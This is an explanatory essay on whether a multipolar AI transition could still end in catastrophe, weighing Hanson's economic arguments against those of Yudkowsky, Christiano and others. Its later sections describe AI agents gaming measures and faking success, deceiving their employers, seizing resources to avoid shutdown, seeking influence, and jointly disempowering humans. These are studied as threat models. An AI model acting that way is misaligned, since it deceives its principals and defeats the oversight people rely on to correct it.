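# Whether an AI transition spread across the whole economy could still be catastrophic

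## The argument that AI progress will be spread across the economy

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many powerful systems there will be. Some expect one project to pull so far ahead that its AI could take over the world. Others expect many firms, laboratories and governments to improve their systems side by side, while buying from and copying one another, so that no single system is ever able to take over. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has defended the second view since 2008, and concludes that most people have little reason to spend effort now on preventing an AI disaster. His critics reply that people could lose control of the world, or die, even if no single system takes over.

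Both sides call a world *multipolar* if it has many centres of power and none can dominate the others. Hanson used the word in a proposal to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for three years of research on such a scenario. A multipolar world would come about through a *distributed transition*, a shift to an AI-run economy in which many organisations advance together and none pulls far ahead.

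### The debate of 2008

Hanson's opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who works on how to build AI with reliably good values. In late 2008, they argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance, and why a small team with an AI should do better. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed a new feature of AI. People accumulate discoveries without changing the brain that makes them, but an AI that could redesign itself would also improve its ability to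 make discoveries. He gave the analogy of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed rises in proportion to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He expected a self-improving AI to stall below some threshold of ability and to improve extremely fast, or "foom", above it. Hanson answered that dozens of things speed one another's growth in any economy, that diminishing returns slow it, and that the net result is usually steady exponential growth.

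### What a local takeoff would take

"Foom" has since become the nickname for what Hanson calls a local intelligence explosion, or *local takeoff*, in which one small project's AI improves so fast that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. In 2017 he laid out the steps. A team and its AI start with resources and abilities that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big improvement in the system's architecture, and the improved system helps find more, while other AI teams improve much less. Eventually the system outperforms the rest of the world, including other AIs, at one decisive task. That task might be theft (taking resources from others while stopping them from taking any back) or innovation (improving its own abilities). The system then gathers resources until it has in effect taken over. The whole process takes hours to months.

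Someone can believe that machines will far surpass people, that they will do so soon, and that a world of smart machines will grow much faster than ours, without expecting a local takeoff. Hanson argues that expecting one also requires believing that an initially small team could beat everyone else combined, including the other teams working on the same problem. In 2023 he added further conditions. The project must keep its key innovation to itself throughout the burst. The system must manage its own enormous internal coordination problems, and it must be an agent with plans and goals of its own, whereas most software is only a tool. For the outcome to be a disaster, a system that tested well beforehand must also turn out to be almost completely at odds with its owners' aims, before anyone notices or can stop it. Hanson grants that all this is logically possible, but he thinks people give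 it far too high a probability.

Hanson also estimated how large the leap would have to be. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it 2²⁰, or about a million, times more powerful. Hanson called that nowhere near enough. The world has roughly 10¹⁰ people, so a system that started at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings to match them all, and its rivals would have to go without those insights in the meantime. Yudkowsky rejected this way of counting because four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, even though a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's. If a better mind can do what no number of lesser minds can, the world's population is a poor measure of what an AI has to beat.

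### Hanson's argument, premise by premise

Hanson has made his positive case in several places, with small variations. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Almost every innovation is tiny compared with the world economy, and AI will improve through a great many such innovations.
2. The gains spread, because developers trade with one another and copy one another, so no project pulls far ahead.
3. The rest of the world can therefore restrain an AI system that goes wrong, as it restrains rogue organisations today, through law, competition, social norms and politics.
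4. The people who build, own and use a system pay most of the price when it misbehaves, so they have their own reasons to keep it under control.
5. Everyone else therefore has little reason to work on AI risk now.

The argument that gains will spread depends on a distinction between two kinds of improvement. Hanson uses "architecture" for a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" for the many small parts that one developer can adopt from another. If AI developers serve real customers, keep to common standards, and improve their systems mainly by adding more and better content, the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the others. A lone team has a better chance if most progress comes from a few deep architectural insights. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture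 is mostly deep insight. Hanson said their main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could get far ahead of the rest, and most of that disagreement is about whether intelligence depends more on architecture or content.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what makes a race lopsided. Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when a product's quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when early wins make later wins easier. Leaked information, shared standards, shares in rival firms and dependence on one another's supplies all narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several conditions, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He focused mostly on recursivity, differences in how the competitors are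 designed, and the way early wins build on one another. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why early wins should help an AI more than they help a human team with good tools. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added that even a big idea usually needs many small matching insights before it works, which smooths out the pace of progress.

The comparison with rogue organisations is the least technical part of the argument and perhaps the most persuasive. Firms, cities and nations are much more powerful than any individual, and in a sense smarter. Nobody can read their motives in detail or approve each of their actions, yet none of them has so far destroyed the world. A firm that harms others can face charges in court, as can its owners and managers. Its victims can stop dealing with it. People it never harmed may also shun it, and win their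 associates' respect for doing so. Political coalitions may shut it out and turn governments against it. These checks work only while the rogue is weaker than the rest of the world, so the argument depends heavily on how local AI progress is.

Hanson restated the case in an April 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, calling it "lawful capitalism". In his account, many organisations supply many AIs, and the best AI in each area has many competitors of similar ability. *Misalignment*, where an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user wants, mostly hurts that developer and user, so they test for it. Hanson expects the worst cases to look like a military coup, or like managers stealing from a firm's owners, and he counts any gains AIs make at their employers' expense as an ordinary cost of delegation. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the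 organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps make developers buy insurance. The fourth premise is thus less absolute than it looks, because Hanson has a remedy for cases where it fails, but that remedy depends on courts that still work and defendants who can still pay.

The conclusion about effort depends on the timing of the danger as well as its size. In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson conceded that a local takeoff would justify early work, because it would happen suddenly and unpredictably in one place, and nobody could do anything about it afterwards. If one expected it in about two centuries but had no idea exactly when, the chance of it happening next year would still be about half a per cent, which he thought high enough to act on. Steady and widely shared progress removes that reason, and in his view people can then wait until there are concrete systems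 to study. He added that many people had distanced themselves from the takeoff scenario without giving much other reason for early work.

A person who accepts this argument can grant that AI systems may be deceptive and hostile and still reject the usual story of takeover, on the grounds that no such system would be strong enough to win. For example, a 2016 post on the economics blog Econlib accepts that an AI might hide its real thoughts from its programmers until it was nearly certain of victory. But the post rejects the claim about rapid gains and large differences in capability, and concludes that Hanson won the debate.

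### Distributed does not mean slow

Hanson expects AI to advance in many small steps, but he does not expect the pace to be gentle. In 2023 he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, most likely to an economy dominated by AI. The transition would last roughly a decade. Afterwards the economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, might double every few months or faster, and a further jump to a still faster pace might follow within a year or two.

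At today's pace, the economy would take 150 years to double ten times, which would make it about a thousand times larger. If it doubled every four months, the same growth would take forty months, which could fall within a single parliamentary term. In 2008, Hanson guessed an even shorter doubling time, between a week and a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project would do the growing and how abruptly the change would begin, but they agreed that the world would then move at a bewildering speed.

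Yudkowsky even supplied a small model of fast growth with no dominant project in it. Suppose computing power *y* in an ordinary civilisation grows as *y* = eᵗ, so its rate of increase at time *t* is also eᵗ. If the researchers themselves run on the computers, they think faster as the hardware improves. Yudkowsky wrote the new rate of increase as dy/dt = eʸ, whose solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a constant. As *t* approaches *C*, *y* goes to infinity. He offered this as a naive calculation, valid only for as long as the ordinary trend in computing would have continued. The equation describes a whole civilisation, and it would be the same whether one owner held all the machines or a million owners held one each.

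The speed of a takeoff is therefore a separate question from whether it is local. Yudkowsky said that a takeoff lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson replied that if others could see the AI after the first year, they would have a year to destroy it. A distributed transition has no single AI to destroy, so any protection people have must come from something else.

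### From "no single ruler" to "no catastrophe"

Critics of Hanson can accept his first two premises and still dispute his step from "no single system takes over" to "no catastrophe". Yudkowsky made this objection in a comment on one of Hanson's last posts in the 2008 series, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. If the AIs have no built-in regard for people, he argued, they could all gain by agreeing to exclude the slow and defenceless humans from the system. Hanson answered that AIs would need property and law to keep the peace among themselves, so they would be reluctant to damage either by turning on people.

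That answer adds a premise that does not follow from the small size of each innovation. The judges, customers and voters who restrain a rogue firm today are people. In an economy that AI systems largely run, most of those who could restrain a rogue AI would be other AIs, or organisations that depend on them. They may well stop it from robbing them, but the fact that each of them is small does not imply that they would stop it from robbing people, or refrain from robbing people themselves. Hanson's remark in 2023 that people as a whole would do fine even if some ventures suffered the equivalent of a coup also relies on an added premise, that the coups come one at a time.

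If Hanson is right about innovation, he has dealt with only one of three worries about AI that he has listed himself. In August 2017 he ran a Twitter poll that offered three reasons to make AI risk a priority now: a local takeoff in which one AI takes over the world, "value drift", in which the future has bad values by default, and a collapse of property rights. Only a local takeoff requires one system to dominate. Values can drift in a world of a thousand competing firms, and property rights can fail whenever a strong enough coalition stops respecting them.

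His answer on value drift is instead a judgement about what matters, so evidence about how innovation works cannot settle it. He observes that every generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next one, and has at best saved enough for a comfortable retirement. He thinks the problem of keeping today's humans in charge of all their successors, biological or artificial, is very hard and "not obviously worth solving".

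Value drift does not require misaligned AI either. Every system might do what its own developer or user wants, which one can call *single-system alignment*, while the systems' combined effect is a world that hardly anybody wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are therefore not enough.

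### Three ways it could end badly

The word "catastrophe" covers several outcomes in this dispute, and an argument that rules out one may not rule out the others. One outcome is human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues describe two more that people survive, at least for a time. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure even their basic needs, although the economy around them is rich, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep considerable wealth, and may even grow richer, but their share of the world's wealth shrinks, as does the share of its decisions they make.

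The two sides' values differ most over relative disempowerment. Hanson grants in Quillette that AIs' share of wealth may grow until people, though comfortable, are no longer central to running civilisation. He notes that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position fairly, under the rules that now decide which humans get to run things. Kulveit and colleagues, who are among those critics, would count it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below its present level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which an existential catastrophe requires that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. More automation or more dependence on machines would not be enough.

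By that test, a comfortable retirement for humanity would be a catastrophe only if people could no longer change their minds about it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would stay comfortable. They think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and other resources, and could not insist on getting them once they had permanently lost their influence. Readers who share Hanson's calm about relative disempowerment still need a reason to think the decline would stop there.

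## Whether AI agents would cheat their human employers

Hanson treats whatever AI systems gain at their employers' expense as an ordinary drawback of delegation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that people who delegate to AI could lose control over the future. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world where many AI systems do useful work, rather than one where a single malicious AI catches its creators by surprise. In Part I, those systems get better at producing results that look good by the available measures, while people slowly lose the ability to tell whether the results are good. Part II adds systems that seek influence for its own sake and may all fail people at once.

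### Getting what people can measure

Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. A campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick experiment can measure success. The helper has to understand the problem and have reasons to expect a good outcome. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score best.

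One of his examples is law enforcement. Nobody can directly measure how safe a city is, so officials rely on proxies such as the numbers of reported crimes and complaints, and how secure residents say they feel. Preventing crime improves all three, but a system that searches widely enough will find other ways to improve them. It can hide police failures, discourage complaints and create a false sense of security. Eventually it can manipulate and coerce citizens. None of this makes anyone safer, but the search will select these methods wherever they raise the score more easily than preventing crime does.

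People will notice some of this and respond by choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. Christiano expects that to work for a while. As the arrangement grows more complex, however, correcting it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that job to AI systems as well. Those systems also learn by trial and error and need a measure of success. An automated police inspectorate, for instance, might learn to produce reassuring inspections. Eventually, large attempts at reform meet resistance from millions of systems, each pursuing a simple target.

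There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a time. Many vaguely sense trouble, but the reforms they demand are poorly targeted, and experts disagree about whether the purposes that AI systems effectively serve are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Human values become one of many forces shaping the future, and not a particularly strong one.

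Part I requires the measures to drift away from what people want faster than people can repair them, but it doesn't require a system to hate people or plot against them. Ben Garfinkel, another AI risk researcher, has offered a historical reason for doubt. Since the industrial revolution, societies have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has kept getting better. That record counts against an early breakdown, but it is weaker evidence about the later stages of Christiano's story, because throughout those two centuries the checking was done by people about as clever as the people they checked.

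### Hanson's reply

Christiano remarked that the early stages would look much like the principal–agent problems of human institutions, and Hanson based his reply on that comparison. In economics, a principal is someone who pays an agent to act on their behalf. If the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may collect an *agency rent*, a gain beyond the pay needed to hire it. The principal may also get less of what they wanted even if the agent gains nothing, which Hanson calls *agency failure*.

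In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (April 2019), Hanson argued that both losses should grow roughly in line with the activity. Suppose a project is worth 100 to an employer, who loses 10 through agency problems. If the project were twice the size, it would be worth 200 and the employer would lose 20, keeping 180 instead of 90. More capable AI would bring larger rents, but it would also leave people with more. As Hanson read Christiano, he was predicting that the losses would outgrow the gains so much that capable agents would leave people much worse off than before. Hanson knew of no support for this in the agency literature, which he counted at 234,000 papers on Google Scholar.

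Economists have found that delegation is harder when the agent's information and actions are better hidden, and when luck has more influence on the outcome. Impatience and fear of risk on either side also make it harder, as does having an agent with few substitutes or a group of agents who can easily coordinate. Hanson pointed out that the agent's intelligence is not among these conditions. The standard models assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet the agents usually earn only a modest rent.

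He also asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who must hire people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing a more capable manager, or if all the candidates became more capable. He suspected the opposite. He allowed that the relation between people and AI might be special in some way, but thought that anyone who believed so had to show it. In his view, even an unusually severe problem would not justify early work.

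In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson gave the example of an AI that schedules taxis. If it stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the taxi firm would quickly notice and replace it. More generally, he expected competition to restrain AIs as it restrains employers and landlords today, and people to have their own AI advisers. The taxi example favors his argument, though, because passengers know whether their taxi arrived. Residents can't tell as easily whether the police have made a city safer or only made it look safer.

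### The cleverness of the employer

Christiano replied that the standard models also assume a perfectly rational principal, in this case the employer. Such an employer foresees every trick available to the agent, writes the contract accordingly, and never agrees to a contract it expects to be worse than hiring nobody. These assumptions by themselves rule out a ruinous contract. Christiano suggested treating a gap in intelligence like a gap in information, because an employer who cannot work out the consequences of an action is in much the same position as one who cannot observe the action.

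Hanson disagreed. He said that only some kinds of hidden information cause trouble, mainly information about the agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no clear reason why smarter agents should have much more of it. He added that economists had modelled perfectly rational agents working for principals of limited rationality, and had not found huge extra rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, Hanson pointed to three papers and a search engine. The reader reported that the three papers either paired limited agents with fully rational principals or limited both sides equally.

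Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson ran into the same difficulty when they reviewed this literature in 2020. They searched widely and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists have had little reason to study this case, because the principal in most of the contracts that interest them is a firm and the agent is a worker or a customer. The modest rents in the standard models are therefore poor evidence about agents who are much cleverer than their employers, though they are good evidence about cases where both are clever.

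The example of the rich child also drew objections. Christiano said that the child suffers when a neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child must defer more and more to its own advisers in a contest it no longer understands. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, looked at children who had actually ruled through agents. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the protector who became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists seldom see such cases because they study settings where strong institutions punish gross betrayal.

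As one of Armstrong's readers pointed out, a list of deposed child rulers cannot show that a gap in understanding makes delegation more dangerous. Advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. Showing this would require evidence that advisers depose children more often than adults, which Armstrong did not offer. His examples do show that an agent's gain can far exceed a modest rent when nobody can punish the agent.

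### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows where rents come from. An employer has a job worth 100 if it succeeds. Working properly costs the agent 10, and the job then succeeds nine times in ten. An idle agent achieves nothing, but the employer's imperfect measure still registers a success half the time. The employer cannot see whether the agent worked, so it pays a bonus *b* whenever the measure registers a success. It cannot fine the agent for failure, and the agent would earn nothing elsewhere.

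The agent gains 0.9*b* − 10 on average if it works and 0.5*b* if it idles. Working is at least as good for the agent as idling only if 0.4*b* is at least 10, so the smallest bonus that induces effort is 25. The agent then earns 22.5 on average for work that cost it 10, which leaves a rent of 12.5. The employer gets work worth 90 on average, pays 22.5 for it and gains 67.5. An employer who could watch the agent would pay only 10 and gain 80.

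Now suppose the agent learns a way to fake success that costs it nothing and works with probability 0.8. The employer knows this and adjusts the contract. The agent will now work only if 0.9*b* − 10 is at least 0.8*b*, so the bonus has to rise to 100. The agent's rent becomes 80 and the employer's gain falls to zero. The table adds two cases in between.

| Chance of measured success without real work | Smallest bonus that induces effort | Agent's rent | Employer's gain |
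|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| 0.6 | 33.3 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

In general, if effort costs *c*, and the agent passes the employer's check with probability *p* when it does the work and *q* when it doesn't, the bonus is *c*/(*p* − *q*) and the rent is *cq*/(*p* − *q*). The agent's intelligence isn't in the formula, so it matters only through its effect on these variables. Greater intelligence helps the employer if it raises *p* or lowers *c*. It hurts the employer if it raises *q*, and the harm grows faster as *q* approaches *p*. Hanson is right that a smarter agent is not automatically a worse one, and Christiano's worry amounts to a claim that greater intelligence raises *q*. The table also partly supports Hanson, because the employer still gains 45 when the rent is nearly three times the original.

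Competition among agents reduces the rent less than one might expect. If a rival offers to do the original job for a bonus of 20, the employer should refuse, because the rival would gain 8 by working and 10 by idling. A deposit would help more. If the agent paid the employer 12.5 for the right to do the job, the rent would disappear and the employer would gain the full 80. An AI system that owns nothing cannot pay a deposit, but its developer could pay it.

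The employer never does worse than zero in the table, because it understands the situation and can decline to hire. An employer who doesn't know about the faking still offers a bonus of 25, but the agent now prefers faking, which brings in 20 on average, to working, which brings in 12.5. The employer pays an average of 20 per job and receives nothing. Yet its records show a success four times out of five, so it believes that it gains 60 each time. This is a small-scale version of Part I of Christiano's story. The loss per job is only the wasted bonus, unless the faking also damages something that the employer or other people care about. The employer's false belief is more serious, because it gives the employer a reason to hire more agents of the same sort.

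### How far the economics carries over

Carlier and Davidson, who received comments on their work from both Hanson and Christiano, concluded that the principal–agent literature neither refutes Christiano nor gives him much support. Besides the shortage of models with less rational principals, they found that results depend heavily on each model's details, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another. They did not expect a general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be.

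Most of these models assume that courts will enforce any lawful contract. Armstrong thought Hanson's argument failed because of this assumption, since institutions might not be able to constrain powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson disagreed. They found enforcement plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, and also later if powerful AI systems help enforce the contracts. They also argued that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using them. A reader doubted this, and Part I supports the doubt because it is about people who cannot tell that anything is wrong. Another reader said that people mostly delegate to software by designing and training it, without a contract. On that view, courts matter less than whether training has instilled the aims the developer intended.

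The models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, gave an example of how easily things go wrong without that knowledge. Someone might reward an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking that the only way to do it is to capture and store the gas. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that removes carbon dioxide but also kills everyone, the reward gives it an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett thought economists had paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions, and he warned against reading the literature as proof that they cannot happen. The danger depends on how often principals will overlook a disastrous option, which these models can't be used to estimate because they assume it never happens.

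Hanson was not persuaded, because critics can say of any theory that its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions sensitive to them. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused a large share of real agency problems. He thought his critics must therefore either argue that unawareness of AI systems' options is far greater than any unawareness in ordinary life, or build the missing models themselves. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the extreme scenarios involve unawareness on a very different scale, and that this counts somewhat against those scenarios. But they thought such unawareness would follow naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

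*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, draws on another part of economics, the study of contracts that fail to cover every situation. A reward for an AI system resembles such a contract, because its designer cannot list every forbidden side effect. Hanson gives a partial answer in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with the writer Richard Hanania. Employers leave much unsaid about which resources people may use and what they should leave alone, and people typically stay within those limits. An AI surrounded by a million others of similar ability would have to respect limits too, if only to avoid angering the rest. This protects people only to the extent that some of the other AIs act for them and can see what the first one is doing.

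Carlier and Davidson's last point is that ordinary rents can still lead to extreme outcomes, because a rent measures what an agent gains from the job and not what it does with those gains afterwards. If a worker spends their wages on a gun and shoots their employer, the rent may still have been ordinary. Christiano told them that his scenario did not imply enormous rents. Rents of a normal size would make AI systems collectively richer, which would give humanity a new kind of competitor. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would lose part of their share of influence over the future, and they could lose much more if there were a conflict.

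Christiano had already said something similar in 2019, in response to Hanson's post, and it baffled Hanson. He told AI Impacts that September that he had thought the whole point of the essay was agency problems, and that if Christiano was worried about the redistribution of wealth, any large social change might cause that. Hanson's reading was understandable, since Christiano had written that corporations would turn to manipulation, extortion and theft, and Carlier and Davidson agreed that it was reasonable. But Hanson's original objection does not rule out the clarified worry. In the first row of the table, the agent takes 12.5 of a total gain of 80, or about 16 per cent, which an employer could tolerate. If AI systems took such a share throughout the economy and reinvested it, while people spent most of theirs, the systems' wealth could still overtake people's.

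For that to happen, the AI systems would have to keep what they gain. Hanson observed that most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and that most of the wealth AI generates could likewise go to the people who own it. Christiano agreed that AI systems would grow rich through rents, not merely by being capable. A system has little chance to save anything if its owner switches it off after each task, but it has more if it runs for years, manages accounts or buys computing power. Its gains could also take the form of access, computing power or the trust of people who rely on its advice.

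### What language models do for their employers

Language models now work as agents, so researchers can test some of this directly. S. Phelps and R. Ranson ran an early test in 2023, and a comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* summarizes it. They argued that the usual picture of one designer and one AI leaves out the user. A company trains a model, and someone else uses it for a purpose that may conflict with what the model learned in training. They gave agents based on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4, a simple online shopping task in which the agent's values and the user's could conflict, and varied how much the user could know. Agents based on both models overrode the user's objectives.

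GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly when the balance of information changed, whereas GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values it already had. If greater capability always led an agent to exploit hidden information, one would expect the opposite. The result does show that a principal–agent conflict can arise without the agent seeking to enrich itself, because the user wants something that the developer trained the model to avoid. But the task was simple and both models are now several generations old, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a current system could fake success on a long, complicated job.

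More recent work extends the economists' framework, but often treats the similarity to ordinary agency problems as a reason to start work on remedies, whereas Hanson expected the usual remedies to be enough. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people or other agents. It uses the term "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does. Its main example is scheming, in which an agent pursues a hidden goal, and it argues that economists who design rules for self-interested parties had already defined several forms of scheming under other names. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the economic theory, together with the common law of agency, to systems that carry out complex tasks with little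 human involvement.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* also covers cases where the employer is itself an AI. A person might give a goal to one agent, which divides the work among others and reports back. Each handover creates a new principal-agent relationship with its own hidden information, and the person sees only the final report. If an agent lower down fakes its part and the agent above misses it, the person receives a false report, even though the agent that delivers it may have tried to be honest. Automated inspectors at every level would make faking less likely to succeed if they repeated the work or tested the results independently. But inspectors that learn mainly from whether people accept their reports would bring back the problem Christiano described, because they too would learn to satisfy the measure.

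## Why many separate AI systems could fail together

An automated inspector is useful only if it doesn't share the blind spots of the systems it inspects. Hanson's case for safety in numbers depends on the same condition across the whole economy. He argues that everyone else can restrain a rogue system because it is weak compared with all of them together. This works only if most other systems are still behaving well when it goes wrong, so one system's failure must not make the others' much more likely.

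### What a shared cause does to the odds

The chance that many AI systems fail together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. In an example with invented numbers, ten suppliers provide the AI systems that an economy runs on. Each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, and society can cope as long as fewer than five fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance that a particular five fail while the other five don't is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, and there are 252 ways to choose the five. Including the much smaller chances of six or more failures, the total is about 2.4 in 100 million per year, or once in roughly 40 million years.

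If there is also a 0.2 per cent chance each year of an event that makes all ten fail together, such as a flaw in a component they all use, five or more will fail together about once in 500 years, which is about 80,000 times as often as without it. Yet each supplier's own record barely changes, because its yearly chance of failing rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. There is also a 90 per cent chance that the shared event won't happen in fifty years. People should therefore expect a long run of isolated failures that the rest of the economy handles well, whether or not the shared risk exists, so seeing one shouldn't reassure them much.

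Adding suppliers protects only against independent failures. With twenty independent suppliers, the chance that at least half fail in one year is about 2 in a million billion, but a flaw that all twenty share still has a 1 in 500 chance of striking each year. Having suppliers that react differently to the same event helps far more. The table assumes that the event raises each of ten suppliers' chance of failing that year to a given level, and that each then fails or survives independently of the others.

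| Each supplier's chance of failing when the shared event strikes | Five or more fail together about once in | Risk compared with full independence |
|---|---|---|
| No shared event | 40 million years | 1 |
| 10% | 300,000 years | 140 times |
| 50% | 800 years | 50,000 times |
| 100% | 500 years | 80,000 times |

Nobody knows how likely a shared event is. But even if the chance of one that brought down all ten were only one in a million per year, it would still be forty times the independent risk.

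A similar calculation applies to smaller errors that people hope will average out. If many agents' errors have the same variance and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error across *n* agents is ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n* times that of a single agent. A hundred independent agents cut the variance to 1 per cent of a single agent's, but if ρ is 0.5, it stays above half however many agents there are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) applies this idea to financial markets, where language-model agents that behave alike leave a risk in their combined trades that diversification can't remove.

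### Christiano's sudden breakdown

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, the shared cause is how developers produce AI systems. Machine learning tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. Suppose one of these policies seeks influence for its own sake and understands its situation well enough to see that scoring well will gain it influence. Training will keep that policy because it scores just as well as one that simply does the job.

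Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training will produce systems that seek influence. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to do so, whereas the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. He is partly reassured because training makes small changes to policies that already succeed, so it might produce systems that roughly do the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to gain by seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid them.

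Influence-seeking AI systems are hard to remove once they exist. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful and straightforward, then seeming helpful and straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Anyone trying to suppress these systems needs information they lack, or they can avoid detection. If AI systems come to outthink people, people will have to automate the suppression too, and training may make the suppressing system seek influence as well.

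Influence-seeking AI systems could look like a success for a long time, because they gain more influence by making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Now and then, an automated company might disappear with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to stop officials from shutting it down. People would deal with these cases, but if they handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for expensive precautions.

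Eventually people depend on these systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed at once. A system that turned on people earlier would have lost its position, but now it might keep its influence after a collapse, so it no longer gains by behaving well. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to the shock. Their failures put other systems in circumstances unlike any in their training, and frightened people make mistakes too. People can usually rebuild after cascading failures in other complex systems, but here they would have to rebuild among powerful influence-seeking systems that they can't get rid of. This could happen without visible destruction. For example, military leaders might find that machines ignore their orders and that every way of responding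 also depends on machines.

Lost skills are one reason why recovery could become impossible. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models a financial market in which people's judgement deteriorates as they rely on AI. The market can become dependent on similar AI systems, and reducing that dependence to its earlier level doesn't return the market to its earlier state, because people's judgement has worsened in the meantime. The result is theoretical and depends on how fast people actually lose these skills.

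Competition between many developers does not prevent the first step of Christiano's story, in which trial and error can produce AI systems that seek influence. He meant the argument to apply whether the trial and error happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting firms, and he thought a messy, distributed world would give influence-seekers more opportunities. But he doesn't show how many systems would seek influence, or that they would act at the same time.

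### Similar errors, similar goals and joint action

Similar errors, similar goals and joint action are different things, though discussions of this danger often treat them as one. Two fraud detectors that approve the same forged invoice make a similar error, but neither is trying to steal the money. Two systems that each try to control the same data centre have similar goals, which makes them rivals. Firms in a cartel act jointly even though each would like the others to go bankrupt.

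*Correlated misalignment* is misalignment that appears in many AI systems at once because of a shared cause. Christiano's ending requires more than similar errors, but it doesn't require a conspiracy. In a bank run, depositors don't need to coordinate, because each withdrawal makes waiting riskier for the rest. Influence-seeking systems could turn on people in the same way, each responding to the disorder earlier ones caused. They could remain rivals throughout, or they could combine to seize people's property and divide it.

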